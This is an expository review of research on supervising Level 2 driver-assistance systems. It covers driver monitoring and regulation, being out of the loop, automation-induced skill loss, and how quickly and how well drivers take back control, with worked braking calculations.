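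Both remedies act only after attention has lapsed. Cooperative steering is meant to keep the driver involved before that happens. The driver can steer within the lane, for instance to leave more room beside a lorry, and lane centring stays on. In other systems the same movement switches it off, which is how the Tesla driver in Warwickshire lost lane centring without noticing.

Mueller surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation for IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's stopped lane centring when the driver steered. Participants watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. One video showed a clear road. In the others, the car overtook a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line, either steadily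 or after weaving in and out of its lane.

Owners of the two types of system gave similar answers about keeping their hands off the wheel on the clear road. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, by 26% beside the steady trailer and 29% beside the weaving one.

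People gave these answers about what they would do on a screen, not in traffic, and they may overstate how careful they are. Owners also chose their cars, so Ford and Nissan drivers may differ from Tesla and General Motors drivers in ways unrelated to the steering. But each pair included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

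Most owners believed their system let them share the steering, whether or not it did. If the design affects owners, it probably does so through habit. Mueller suggests that people who have to keep switching a system back on after steering may become reluctant to steer at all.

The Volvo field study examined how drivers actually behaved with software updates that, according to Volvo, let them steer more before lane centring became inactive. Group C, which drove after both updates, let go of the wheel for an average of about four seconds at a time, compared with 11 seconds for group A in its second fortnight. Yet group C was the most distracted of the three groups. Cooperative steering may keep drivers' hands near the wheel without keeping their eyes on the road, so it could complement a driver-monitoring camera but not replace one.

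### Rules and ratings in late 2026

Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 and applies in the European Union and other countries that have adopted it. If a driver's prolonged inattention makes the car begin an emergency stop more than once, the car must lock the driver out of partial automation for the rest of the trip. The Autopilot version in the Tesla study was stricter and locked drivers out the first time. The regulation permits cooperative steering but does not require it. It also bars manufacturers from misleading customers about a system's capabilities or level of automation.

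The original text required hands on the wheel and left its paragraphs on hands-free driving blank. In January 2026 a UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, adopted draft amendments and sent them to the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the road safety group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), reports that the amendments allow the car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but not on other roads. Norway's representative welcomed the draft's stronger driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. A further proposal from April, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as under review, would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways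 without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

If drivers no longer have to keep their hands on the wheel, the camera becomes the main evidence that they are supervising, so outsiders need to be able to check how well it works. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Dutch authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026 and kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request. EU member states may vote on 15 December on whether to approve the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

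Some monitoring rules also apply to cars without Level 2 systems. Dnews reports that every newly registered car in Europe must now have a system that warns a driver who looks away for too long. The World Forum has also adopted a regulation on drowsiness warnings (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026).

Consumer ratings add pressure but have no legal force. By 2020, Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, had begun rating assistance systems on driver monitoring as well as speed and steering control, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). Euro NCAP caps a system's assistance credit at its score for keeping the driver engaged. In the first round, Tesla's Model 3 scored 87% for assistance but 36% for engagement, and received a moderate grade. IIHS published its own ratings of safeguards in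 March 2024, covering eye and hand monitoring, alerts, emergency procedures and cooperative steering, among other things. It rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor and none good.

The United States has relied more on these ratings and on acting after problems emerge. In 2024 Reagan and colleagues presented test programmes as a way to limit misuse in the absence of regulations. Mueller and colleagues noted that NHTSA's guidance on how assistance systems should communicate with drivers dated from 2016, and that the agency was still collecting data on how well existing safeguards worked. NHTSA can also press a manufacturer to recall a system the agency considers unsafe. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to make Autopilot's alerts more prominent and to suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later NHTSA opened another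 investigation into whether those changes were enough.

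## Being out of the loop, and losing practice

A driver steering by hand can always tell whether their last movement worked. When the car drifts towards the lane line, the driver turns the wheel slightly, feels the car respond and watches the line move away. If it moves away too slowly, the driver turns a little more. Engineers call this a control loop, because the result of each action guides the next one.

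In 2004 Dario Salvucci and Rob Gray modelled steering with two points that the driver keeps in view. The near point is the middle of the lane just in front of the car. The far point is something further ahead, such as the inside of a bend or the vehicle in front. Over a short time Δt, the driver changes the steering angle φ by

Δφ = a·Δθ(far) + b·Δθ(near) + c·θ(near)·Δt

where θ is the angle between each point and the direction in which the car is heading, and a, b and c describe how strongly the driver reacts. The first two terms stop the points from sliding sideways across the driver's view. The last one brings the car back to the middle of the lane.

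When lane centring takes over this loop, the driver can still see the road and feel the car turn, but has given no steering command to compare with those sensations. Inattention also has fewer immediate consequences. A driver who looks away for a few seconds while steering by hand may find the car off centre when they look back, whereas with lane centring on, it will usually still be centred.

Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) point out in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* that the layers of driving depend on one another. How a driver places the car within its lane affects which hazards they meet, and therefore which manoeuvres they need. A Level 2 driver still chooses most of those manoeuvres, but with less information from the steering wheel.

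A driver outside the loop can also miss a growing problem because the automation is compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot kept correcting for a failing engine, so the pilot did not realise how much correction the aircraft needed. The plane then fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew recovered it. Similarly, lane centring can hold a car straight in a crosswind, so the driver may not feel how strong the wind is until the system switches off.

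Other failures cause too little change for the driver to notice. In a driving experiment by de Winter, Stanton and their colleagues, participants reacted quickly to obvious events such as a pedestrian crossing or the car ahead braking, but they often didn't react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly.

### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers used the phrase "out of the loop" for years without agreeing on what it meant. Some meant that the driver was not steering, and others that the driver was not paying attention. Merat and her co-authors, who came from universities, research institutes, carmakers and government in Europe, North America and Japan, treated physical control and monitoring as separate questions. They proposed three definitions:

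- **In the loop:** the driver is in physical control of the car and is monitoring the driving situation.
- **On the loop:** the driver is not in physical control but is monitoring the driving situation.
- **Out of the loop:** the driver is not monitoring the driving situation, whether or not they are in physical control.

The "driving situation" includes both the traffic and what the automation is doing. A Level 2 driver who supervises properly is on the loop, while a Level 3 driver reading a book is out of the loop, which Level 3 systems are designed to allow.

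Under these definitions, a driver who has both hands off the wheel but is following the traffic closely is clearly on the loop. A driver who holds the wheel and daydreams is out of the loop, as they would be in an ordinary car. With lane centring on, resting a hand on the wheel does not count as physical control, because the system is steering.

A driver who is watching the road ahead but does not know that a car is close behind is harder to classify. Merat and colleagues say that monitoring requires both paying attention and understanding how the situation will develop. They also treat the three states as regions on a continuum, and this driver is somewhere between on the loop and out of the loop. The missing knowledge may never matter on a clear road, but if a stopped car appears ahead, the driver has to choose between braking and changing lane without knowing what is behind. The definitions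 do not specify how much a driver must know, and it is hard to see how they could for every road.

The drivers who crashed in the Volvo track experiments were looking at the road but wrongly expected the car to act, so on a strict reading they were not fully on the loop. Merat and colleagues suggest that researchers can assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond to an impending collision worse than manual drivers do, but also want evidence about monitoring to confirm it. That evidence is essential because without it the explanation is circular. Researchers would be explaining late responses by saying that drivers were out of the loop, when their only evidence for that is the late responses.

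### Situation awareness

Merat and colleagues based their account of monitoring on situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley defined in terms of three levels:

- **Perception** is noticing the relevant things nearby. On the motorway trip, the driver sees the vehicle ahead swerve.
- **Comprehension** is understanding what they mean. The driver realises that something must be blocking the lane.
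- **Projection** is predicting what will happen next. The driver sees that their own car will hit the obstacle unless they brake.

One way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation at random moments and ask people what is happening in it.

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether automation reduces situation awareness and slows recovery when it fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, with or without the help of an expert system, a program that chooses between options using stored rules. There were five levels of automation:

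1. The participant decided alone.
2. The system gave advice.
3. The system chose an option and acted if the participant agreed.
4. The system acted unless the participant objected.
5. The system acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Full automation caused the largest problem, and intermediate levels caused smaller ones. People who had used automation still knew the facts in front of them but understood less well what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

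This result helps explain how someone can watch a road without being ready to act. But the participants were choosing routes, which a Level 2 driver still does, not controlling a moving car. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strongly it affects supervision on a motorway.

More recently, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster. How well they then carried out the manoeuvre depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what they felt able to do and what the situation demanded. Some of the ratings came from questionnaires completed after each takeover, so a smooth takeover could have led drivers to rate their earlier awareness more highly. The automation had also been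 on for no more than a minute before each takeover, far less than on a typical motorway trip.

### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

Endsley and Kiris's findings fit a wider pattern in which automation improves performance when it works and worsens performance when it fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for this pattern in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They named it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

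A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the work or took on later stages. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A lane departure warning stops after the analysis, while lane centring also chooses and makes the steering correction.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by outcome, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

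| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

The benefit of more automation during normal operation is clearer than the harm after a failure. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure, and five of those found that it was worse with more automation.

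The researchers also separately analysed six experiments that compared systems that only inform people with systems that choose an action for them. Only two of the six, both from the same Berlin group, reported performance after a failure. The average correlation with that performance was −0.90. A correlation this strong would be worrying for Level 2, which chooses and carries out steering corrections, if more experiments confirmed it.

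A single scale of automation can also hide important differences. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students remove moving targets from a screen before they reached the centre, at ten levels of automation. At random moments, control returned to the student for one minute. Students dealt with the most targets when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) concluded that this assistance helped only while the system worked, and that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions. The meta-analysis ranked all ten levels on one scale without separating them by who carried out the actions, so this experiment's correlation between automation and recovery was close to zero. For a Level 2 driver, who carries out the actions may matter more than the overall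 degree of automation.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they observed that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four gave little support for the effect. They then tested the effect with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that with more automation, situation awareness rose and performance after a failure did not get worse.

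Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automation in that experiment had never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed instead, and the automation was there to help the crew follow their procedures. To measure situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings mattered, but not what those readings currently were. The crews' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the study may have been too small to detect a real effect on performance.

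The reply is persuasive about what the nuclear experiment could test, but it does not fix the shortage of realistic studies in the original meta-analysis, as Wickens and colleagues accept. Drivers fall between the two groups of participants. They have years of practice at driving, unlike students learning a new screen task, but most lack the formal training with automation that a nuclear crew has. The nuclear experiment also did not test events in which the automation itself reaches its limit, such as when a Level 2 car approaches a stopped vehicle it has not detected. The meta-analysis therefore gives reason to expect worse recovery, but it cannot be used to estimate how much worse.

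### Steering again after a period of automation

A driver can be fully aware of the traffic and still steer badly for a moment, because steering also depends on knowing how far to turn the wheel. People learn this by feel and keep adjusting it, as they do with the brakes of a hire car. This adjustment is called sensorimotor recalibration.

A change of speed is enough to make it necessary. If we ignore tyre slip, a car of wheelbase L travelling at speed v, with its front wheels turned by a small angle δ in radians, accelerates sideways at approximately

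v²δ / L

Suppose lane centring takes over in slow traffic at 50 km/h and the driver resumes steering at 110 km/h. If sideways acceleration rises with the square of speed, the same turn of the wheel now produces almost five times as much of it. Real cars respond less sharply than this at speed, but the difference is still large. A driver who had been steering throughout would have adjusted gradually as the car sped up.

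In 2016, Holly Russell and colleagues at Stanford University used a test track to study how people steer after taking back control from the car. Drivers steered through a lane change, let the car drive itself back to the start and then steered the course again. In some runs, the researchers changed how strongly the car responded to the wheel. Drivers knew about the change, but they still steered noticeably differently from normal until they had adjusted. A dashboard message might warn drivers to steer gently, but they would still need to turn the wheel to get used to how the car responds.

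In a 2014 simulator study from Merat's group at the University of Leeds, the automation switched off either at regular intervals or because the driver had been looking away from the road. In both cases, drivers then took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. The steering itself had not changed, so drivers may have spent some of that time taking in the road and traffic again.

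Pipkorn's roadworks experiment found no such disturbance, but its drivers had received a takeover request and were driving a real car, which gives more physical feedback than many simulators. Together these studies suggest that unsettled steering lasts less than a minute, and may be negligible when the car handles as it did before and the driver has been warned. But even brief clumsy steering could matter when a stopped car is less than five seconds away.

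Evidence on recalibration is limited. A 2019 review by Callum Mole and colleagues found that research on returning to manual driving often measured how quickly drivers responded, while the processes behind the quality of their steering remained relatively unexplored. Keeping drivers involved in the steering might avoid part of the problem. Merat and colleagues note that a system that steers but gives the driver continuous force feedback through the wheel keeps them in the steering loop to some degree. Drivers who regularly add small steering corrections might also stay calibrated, but this needs testing.

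### Losing skill over months or years

A driver who is out of the loop can get back into it within a single trip. A loss of skill would persist even after the driver was alert, aware of the traffic and used to the steering again, and restoring the skill would take practice. An hour-long experiment cannot measure such a loss. Kaber and Endsley, for example, list the decay of manual control skill among the consequences of being out of the loop, but their trials lasted ten minutes each.

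Airline pilots provide better evidence, because many have supervised autopilots for years. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 of them to fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds had wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

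The study had no record of how well the pilots flew before they began using automation, so it could not measure decline directly. The link with mind-wandering could also have another explanation, such as differences in interest or ability. Still, if the skills people use least consciously were the first to fade, one might expect the opposite pattern.

A larger study found that lack of practice had more effect on hand-flying itself. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. They compared short-haul pilots, who make many landings, with long-haul pilots, who make few. Pilots with more practice flew more precisely, and recent practice mattered more than early training. The two studies are compatible if infrequent practice makes hand-flying less precise without making it fail. Neither study followed the same pilots over several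 years.

If drivers resemble Casner's pilots, they will still be able to hold a lane but will become worse at keeping track of traffic when the car doesn't do it for them. Heikoop and colleagues expected all unused skills to deteriorate. For Level 2, the pilots' results suggest that losing steering skill is less of a worry than losing judgement, especially as newer systems begin changing lanes without being prompted, which may give drivers less practice at choosing gaps in traffic.

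Skill loss could be a bigger or smaller problem for drivers than for pilots. Airlines regularly retest their pilots in simulators, whereas most drivers never take another driving test. But a pilot may fly by hand for only a few minutes of a long flight, while most Level 2 drivers still steer through every town. Drivers who use automation from their first week on the road may never build up the motorway skills that older drivers could lose.

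There is little direct evidence about long-term skill loss in drivers. Merat and colleagues called in 2018 for more knowledge of how behaviour changes over the longer term, and a year later Heikoop and colleagues found very little research on how automation affects driving skill as a whole. The field studies that followed Level 2 drivers for four to eight weeks examined attention, fatigue and distraction, not whether the drivers got worse at driving by hand. A convincing test would measure the same people before and after a year or more of regular use, and compare them with similar drivers who left the automation off. It would need to cover merging and judging gaps as well as steering. Emergency swerves would be less informative because few drivers practise them even without automation.

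## Taking back control: time, quality and failure

Touching the wheel is only one part of taking back control of a Level 2 car. The table breaks a takeover into seven steps, using the stopped car on the motorway trip as the example.

| Step | On the motorway trip | Main ability |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The driver sees the vehicle ahead swerve | Supervision |
| Look | The driver looks at the gap it leaves, then at the mirrors | Supervision |
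| Understand | A stopped car is blocking the lane, and BlueCruise is not slowing for it | Supervision |
| Decide | The driver chooses to intervene, and to brake or change lane | Supervision |
| Move hands and feet | Hands go to the wheel and a foot to the brake | Handling |
| Act | The driver brakes or steers | Handling |
| Stabilise | The driver settles the car's speed and position among the surrounding traffic | Handling, with continued watching |

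Much of what the table calls supervision is the hazard perception drivers already use in manual driving, but realising that the car is not going to brake is new. The steps can overlap, since a cautious driver may move a foot over the brake before knowing whether they will need it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence, from perceiving a signal to steering or braking.

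The time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position seems to vary less than the rest of the takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which this time did not change significantly between scenarios. If that holds generally, slow takeovers are slow mostly because drivers take longer to see, understand and decide, as we would expect from the Delft claim.

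Holding the wheel is not enough to complete a takeover. In the Volvo track experiments, some drivers who were already holding it still hit the obstacle. Even a driver who has made the right decision is still heading for the stopped car when they first press the brake. An international standard, ISO 21959, measures takeover time from the request to "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean the first touch of the controls, and others the first deliberate input. They often define deliberate input as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Both groups stop timing before the car has slowed much.

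### What starts a takeover

Level 3 automation depends on takeover requests, usually a sound and a dashboard message, and much of the experimental research uses them. At Level 2, the hard case is a silent failure, when the system fails without issuing one.

Drivers also take over unprompted when nothing has failed, for example to leave the motorway or because the car is following a lorry too closely for their liking. These takeovers can be impossible to distinguish from those in which the driver caught a silent failure early. Someone who brakes for a queue ahead may never find out whether the car would have braked a second later.

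How a takeover begins affects what researchers can measure. They can precisely time a driver's response to a request. For a silent failure, they have to choose when to start timing, such as when the obstacle came into view or when the system should have reacted. When a driver switches the system off to take an exit, there is no event to time from.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. They defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request or critical event until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79, according to the review by Liang and colleagues.

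That range understates how much drivers differ, because each of the 520 values in the analysis is the mean or median for a group. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers. The distribution has a long tail of slow responses. In the 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher.

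The extremes come from very different tasks. In one experiment, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and participants took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and then combined both approaches in one statistical model. All three methods linked shorter takeover times to:

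- a more urgent situation
- having no handheld device and no visual task such as reading
- having already experienced a takeover in the same experiment
- a request by sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual request or none.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. The effect of urgency suggests that many of the slower drivers could have responded faster but had no reason to. Average times cannot separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that does.

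Drivers also take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget, which is the time before the system reaches its limit. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies, in which takeover times averaged 2.96 seconds and ranged from 1.14 to 15 seconds. The table shows the most common time budgets in their review, as reported by Zhang and colleagues, with the time left calculated from the other two columns.

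| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Eriksson and Stanton then ran a simulator experiment without time pressure. Twenty-six drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. At a simulated 70 mph, they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A car at that speed would travel about 800 metres during the slowest response. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading. The researchers urge designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

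Traffic also affects takeovers. The review by Liang and colleagues includes results from a 2016 experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues, in which drivers had seven seconds to take over. The table gives mean takeover times in seconds.

| Traffic | Younger, no task | Younger, phone conversation | Older, no task | Older, phone conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
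| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Moving from light to medium traffic added about 0.6 to 1 second to takeover times, while talking on the phone added at most 0.4 seconds. Drivers in traffic have more to look at and decide before changing lane. The small effect of conversation is consistent with the meta-analysis, which linked slower takeovers to handheld and visual tasks.

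Takeover times in real cars can differ from those in simulators. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, with average times ranging from 0.83 seconds for one manufacturer to 3.10 seconds for another. These drivers were probably mostly professional testers, so ordinary owners might well be slower.

### Why these times do not apply to silent failures

A takeover request gets the driver's attention and signals that they need to intervene. In a silent failure there is no request, so the driver has to notice the problem and decide whether to intervene, and may wait to see whether the car responds. Researchers who start timing at the request don't measure how long this takes.

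Average takeover times also leave out drivers who never take over. If nine drivers respond in two seconds and a tenth driver hits the obstacle without touching the controls, the mean takeover time is still two seconds. Almost all drivers eventually act after a takeover request, but some of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo track experiments never did.

Level 3 experiments can also overestimate how long a Level 2 driver needs to respond. Many participants in these experiments are reading or watching a video when the request comes, whereas a Level 2 driver should already be looking at the road. An attentive driver who spots a hazard early could respond sooner than someone who first has to stop reading.

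The meta-analysis doesn't resolve this, although it included Level 2 systems and some takeovers without a request. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. They also excluded studies in which the request and a visible hazard came at different times, because they couldn't tell which one drivers were responding to. Both exclusions make sense for measuring takeover time, but they remove situations that Level 2 drivers often face.

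Liang and colleagues propose that cars should predict how long each driver will need to take over and add a buffer. Across ten studies in their review, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the suggested time budget left a further 6.00 seconds, so the car would ask the driver to take over nearly nine seconds ahead. They hypothesize that takeovers improve as the budget grows, then get somewhat worse when it is longer than necessary, but they have not fitted this curve to data. The expected decline has more to do with comfort, efficiency and drivers mistaking early requests for false alarms than with collisions. In one study they cite, older people preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

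This could help at Level 3, but not with an obstacle that a Level 2 car has failed to detect.

### What two seconds cost

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or about 67 mph) when a stationary car comes into view 120 metres ahead. The automation does not react. If the driver starts braking after t seconds and slows at a steady rate a, the total stopping distance from speed v is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

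A car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 64 metres (30²/(2 × 7)) to stop under hard braking at 7 m/s². Each second of delay before braking adds 30 metres.

| Delay before braking | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 94 m | Stops 26 m short |
| 1.86 s | 120 m | Stops just as it reaches the other car |
| 2 s | 124 m | Hits it at 8 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 3 s | 154 m | Hits it at 22 m/s (79 km/h) |

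The driver who waits three seconds has only 30 metres left to brake, and hits the stopped car with over half the original kinetic energy. A driver who took 2.72 seconds, the average in the meta-analysis, would hit it at 19 m/s. This speed is only a rough guide, because most drivers in the meta-analysis were responding to a different kind of event.

The calculation assumes a dry road, full braking force from the start of braking, no automatic emergency braking, and no lane change. How hard the driver brakes matters as much as when they start. At 5 m/s², still firm braking, the car needs 90 metres to stop once braking begins, so even a one-second delay uses up all 120 metres.

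### How a fast takeover can be a poor one

A driver who stamps on the brake within half a second has taken over quickly, but may cause a crash if the danger is a slow lorry 150 metres ahead and a van is close behind. Researchers therefore measure how well drivers take over as well as how fast. In their review, Liang and colleagues identified 38 such indicators but no accepted standard.

Minimum time to collision is the most direct measure of danger. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so it is four seconds when the stopped car comes into view. The minimum is the lowest value reached during the takeover. A higher minimum is usually safer, but a driver can achieve one by braking much harder than necessary, and the measure doesn't account for vehicles behind.

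Peak braking and steering show how violent the manoeuvre was. Turning the wheel sharply at motorway speed can destabilise the car, especially before the driver has readjusted to how it responds. Hard braking also puts pressure on following drivers, as Liang and colleagues point out in their simulator study of takeovers.

Mirror checks show whether the driver looked for other traffic before changing lane. They take time, so a driver with less than two seconds to spare may reasonably skip them and brake. A supervisor who has checked the mirrors throughout the trip may already know that the next lane is clear, so good supervision before an emergency can make a takeover both faster and better.

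In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds to take over did so in 2.10 seconds on average, while those given seven seconds took 2.89. The drivers with less time took over less well, so comparing takeover times alone would make the more dangerous condition look better.

A more recent experiment, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), looked at what happens after the driver's first input. In a simulator, 38 drivers with an average age of 28 each completed six trials, taking over after a spoken request. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a crashed or stopped car blocking the left lane. During the automated part of each trial, drivers had a conversation, did a memory task by ear, or had no extra task.

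The researchers measured the time from the driver's first input to the moment the car stopped or got past the hazard. With no extra task, this took about 15 seconds when the hazard was a pedestrian and 8.6 seconds when it was a blocked lane. Drivers braked harder and varied their speed more for the pedestrian. Neither the conversation nor the memory task significantly changed the duration, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of about two seconds.

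Drivers rated the takeovers as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after simply monitoring. Azimi and colleagues suggest that passive monitoring is itself demanding, which fits the explanation that vigilance fails because of underload. Participants may also have neglected the memory task to watch the road.

The comparison between hazards is hard to interpret. A pedestrian standing in the road may take longer to get past than a blocked lane, however skilful the driver. The pedestrian also consistently appeared earlier in the session, so practice could have helped drivers with the blocked lane. The simulator recorded the car's motion only once a second, which is coarse for judging braking. The researchers excluded trials in which the driver made no identifiable input, so the experiment measures how drivers manoeuvre once they have responded, but not how often they fail to respond.

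### What drivers do on real roads

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled 16,446 clips of real takeovers from Level 2 systems. The clips come from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, mostly in North America. Each covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off, with video of the road and records of speed, pedals and steering. All the cars carried openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, but in about two-thirds of the clips it only recorded while the manufacturer's own system controlled the car.

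Wang and Zhou removed takeovers in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. That left 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or kept following another vehicle.

In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. This suggests that drivers started most of these takeovers themselves, but the median gap was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off, so the order partly reflects how the systems work. The recordings cannot always show whether a driver, a cancel button or the system ended the automation.

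In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts were resolved within about 2.1 seconds, but that roughly a quarter lasted longer than five.

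It would be a mistake to conclude that most of these drivers handled the takeover badly. With a gap s and a closing speed c, time to collision is s/c. If the car is slowing relative to the vehicle ahead at a rate b, time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + s·b / c²

Time to collision therefore keeps falling until b exceeds c²/s. The driver in the stopping example who brakes after one second still has 90 metres left, so c²/s is 10 m/s², more than the braking rate of 7 m/s². Time to collision falls from 3 seconds to about 2.7 over the next second and a half, then starts to rise, and the driver stops with 26 metres to spare. A lower minimum after a takeover is normal even when the driver does well, because the danger continues after the driver first presses the pedal.

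The data also suggest what prompts drivers to step in. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases after the takeover:

braking = 3.21 · v^0.74 · s^−0.22 · (c / s)

Here v is the car's speed. The model also includes a delay of about a third of a second. The ratio c/s measures looming, or how quickly the car is closing relative to the remaining gap. If the model held for the stopped car in the example, it would give braking of about 3.5 m/s² at 120 metres, 4.9 at 90 metres and nearly 19 at 30 metres, which is more than an ordinary car can achieve.

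Wang and Zhou then compared the automation with this human model in the moments before drivers took over. For each 0.01 per second by which looming exceeded the model's prediction, the odds that the system would switch off in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. The analysis already controlled for looming itself, so drivers may have been judging the car partly by how they would have braked, which is the kind of judgement supervision requires. But the extra measure improved predictions only slightly, and it does not measure what any individual driver expected.

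They also reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as a small margin or hard braking. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. The researchers could not identify the cause from the recordings and had no access to the manufacturers' internal data on which vehicle the system was following. Still, the 97 cases look like the silent failures that Level 2 drivers have to catch, and in these cases the drivers did take over.

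Some of the 364 drivers contributed far more clips than others. Many sent in their own recordings, and people who install openpilot may know more about driver assistance than the average owner. Deciding what counted as a planned manoeuvre was also partly subjective. When the researchers relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

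### Most takeovers are routine

This attention to emergencies may give a distorted picture, because drivers take over constantly and almost always without trouble. Wang and Zhou's labels support this. About 60% of the full set of clips show a turn, a lane change or a stop for traffic control. Among the takeovers they screened for danger, the minimum time to collision fell below two seconds in 142 of the 3,662 cases where they could measure it, or about 4%.

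The objection is right that drivers who have decided to take over can generally steer and brake well enough. This is consistent with the test-track results with takeover requests, and it is evidence against the claim that every return to manual control is dangerous.

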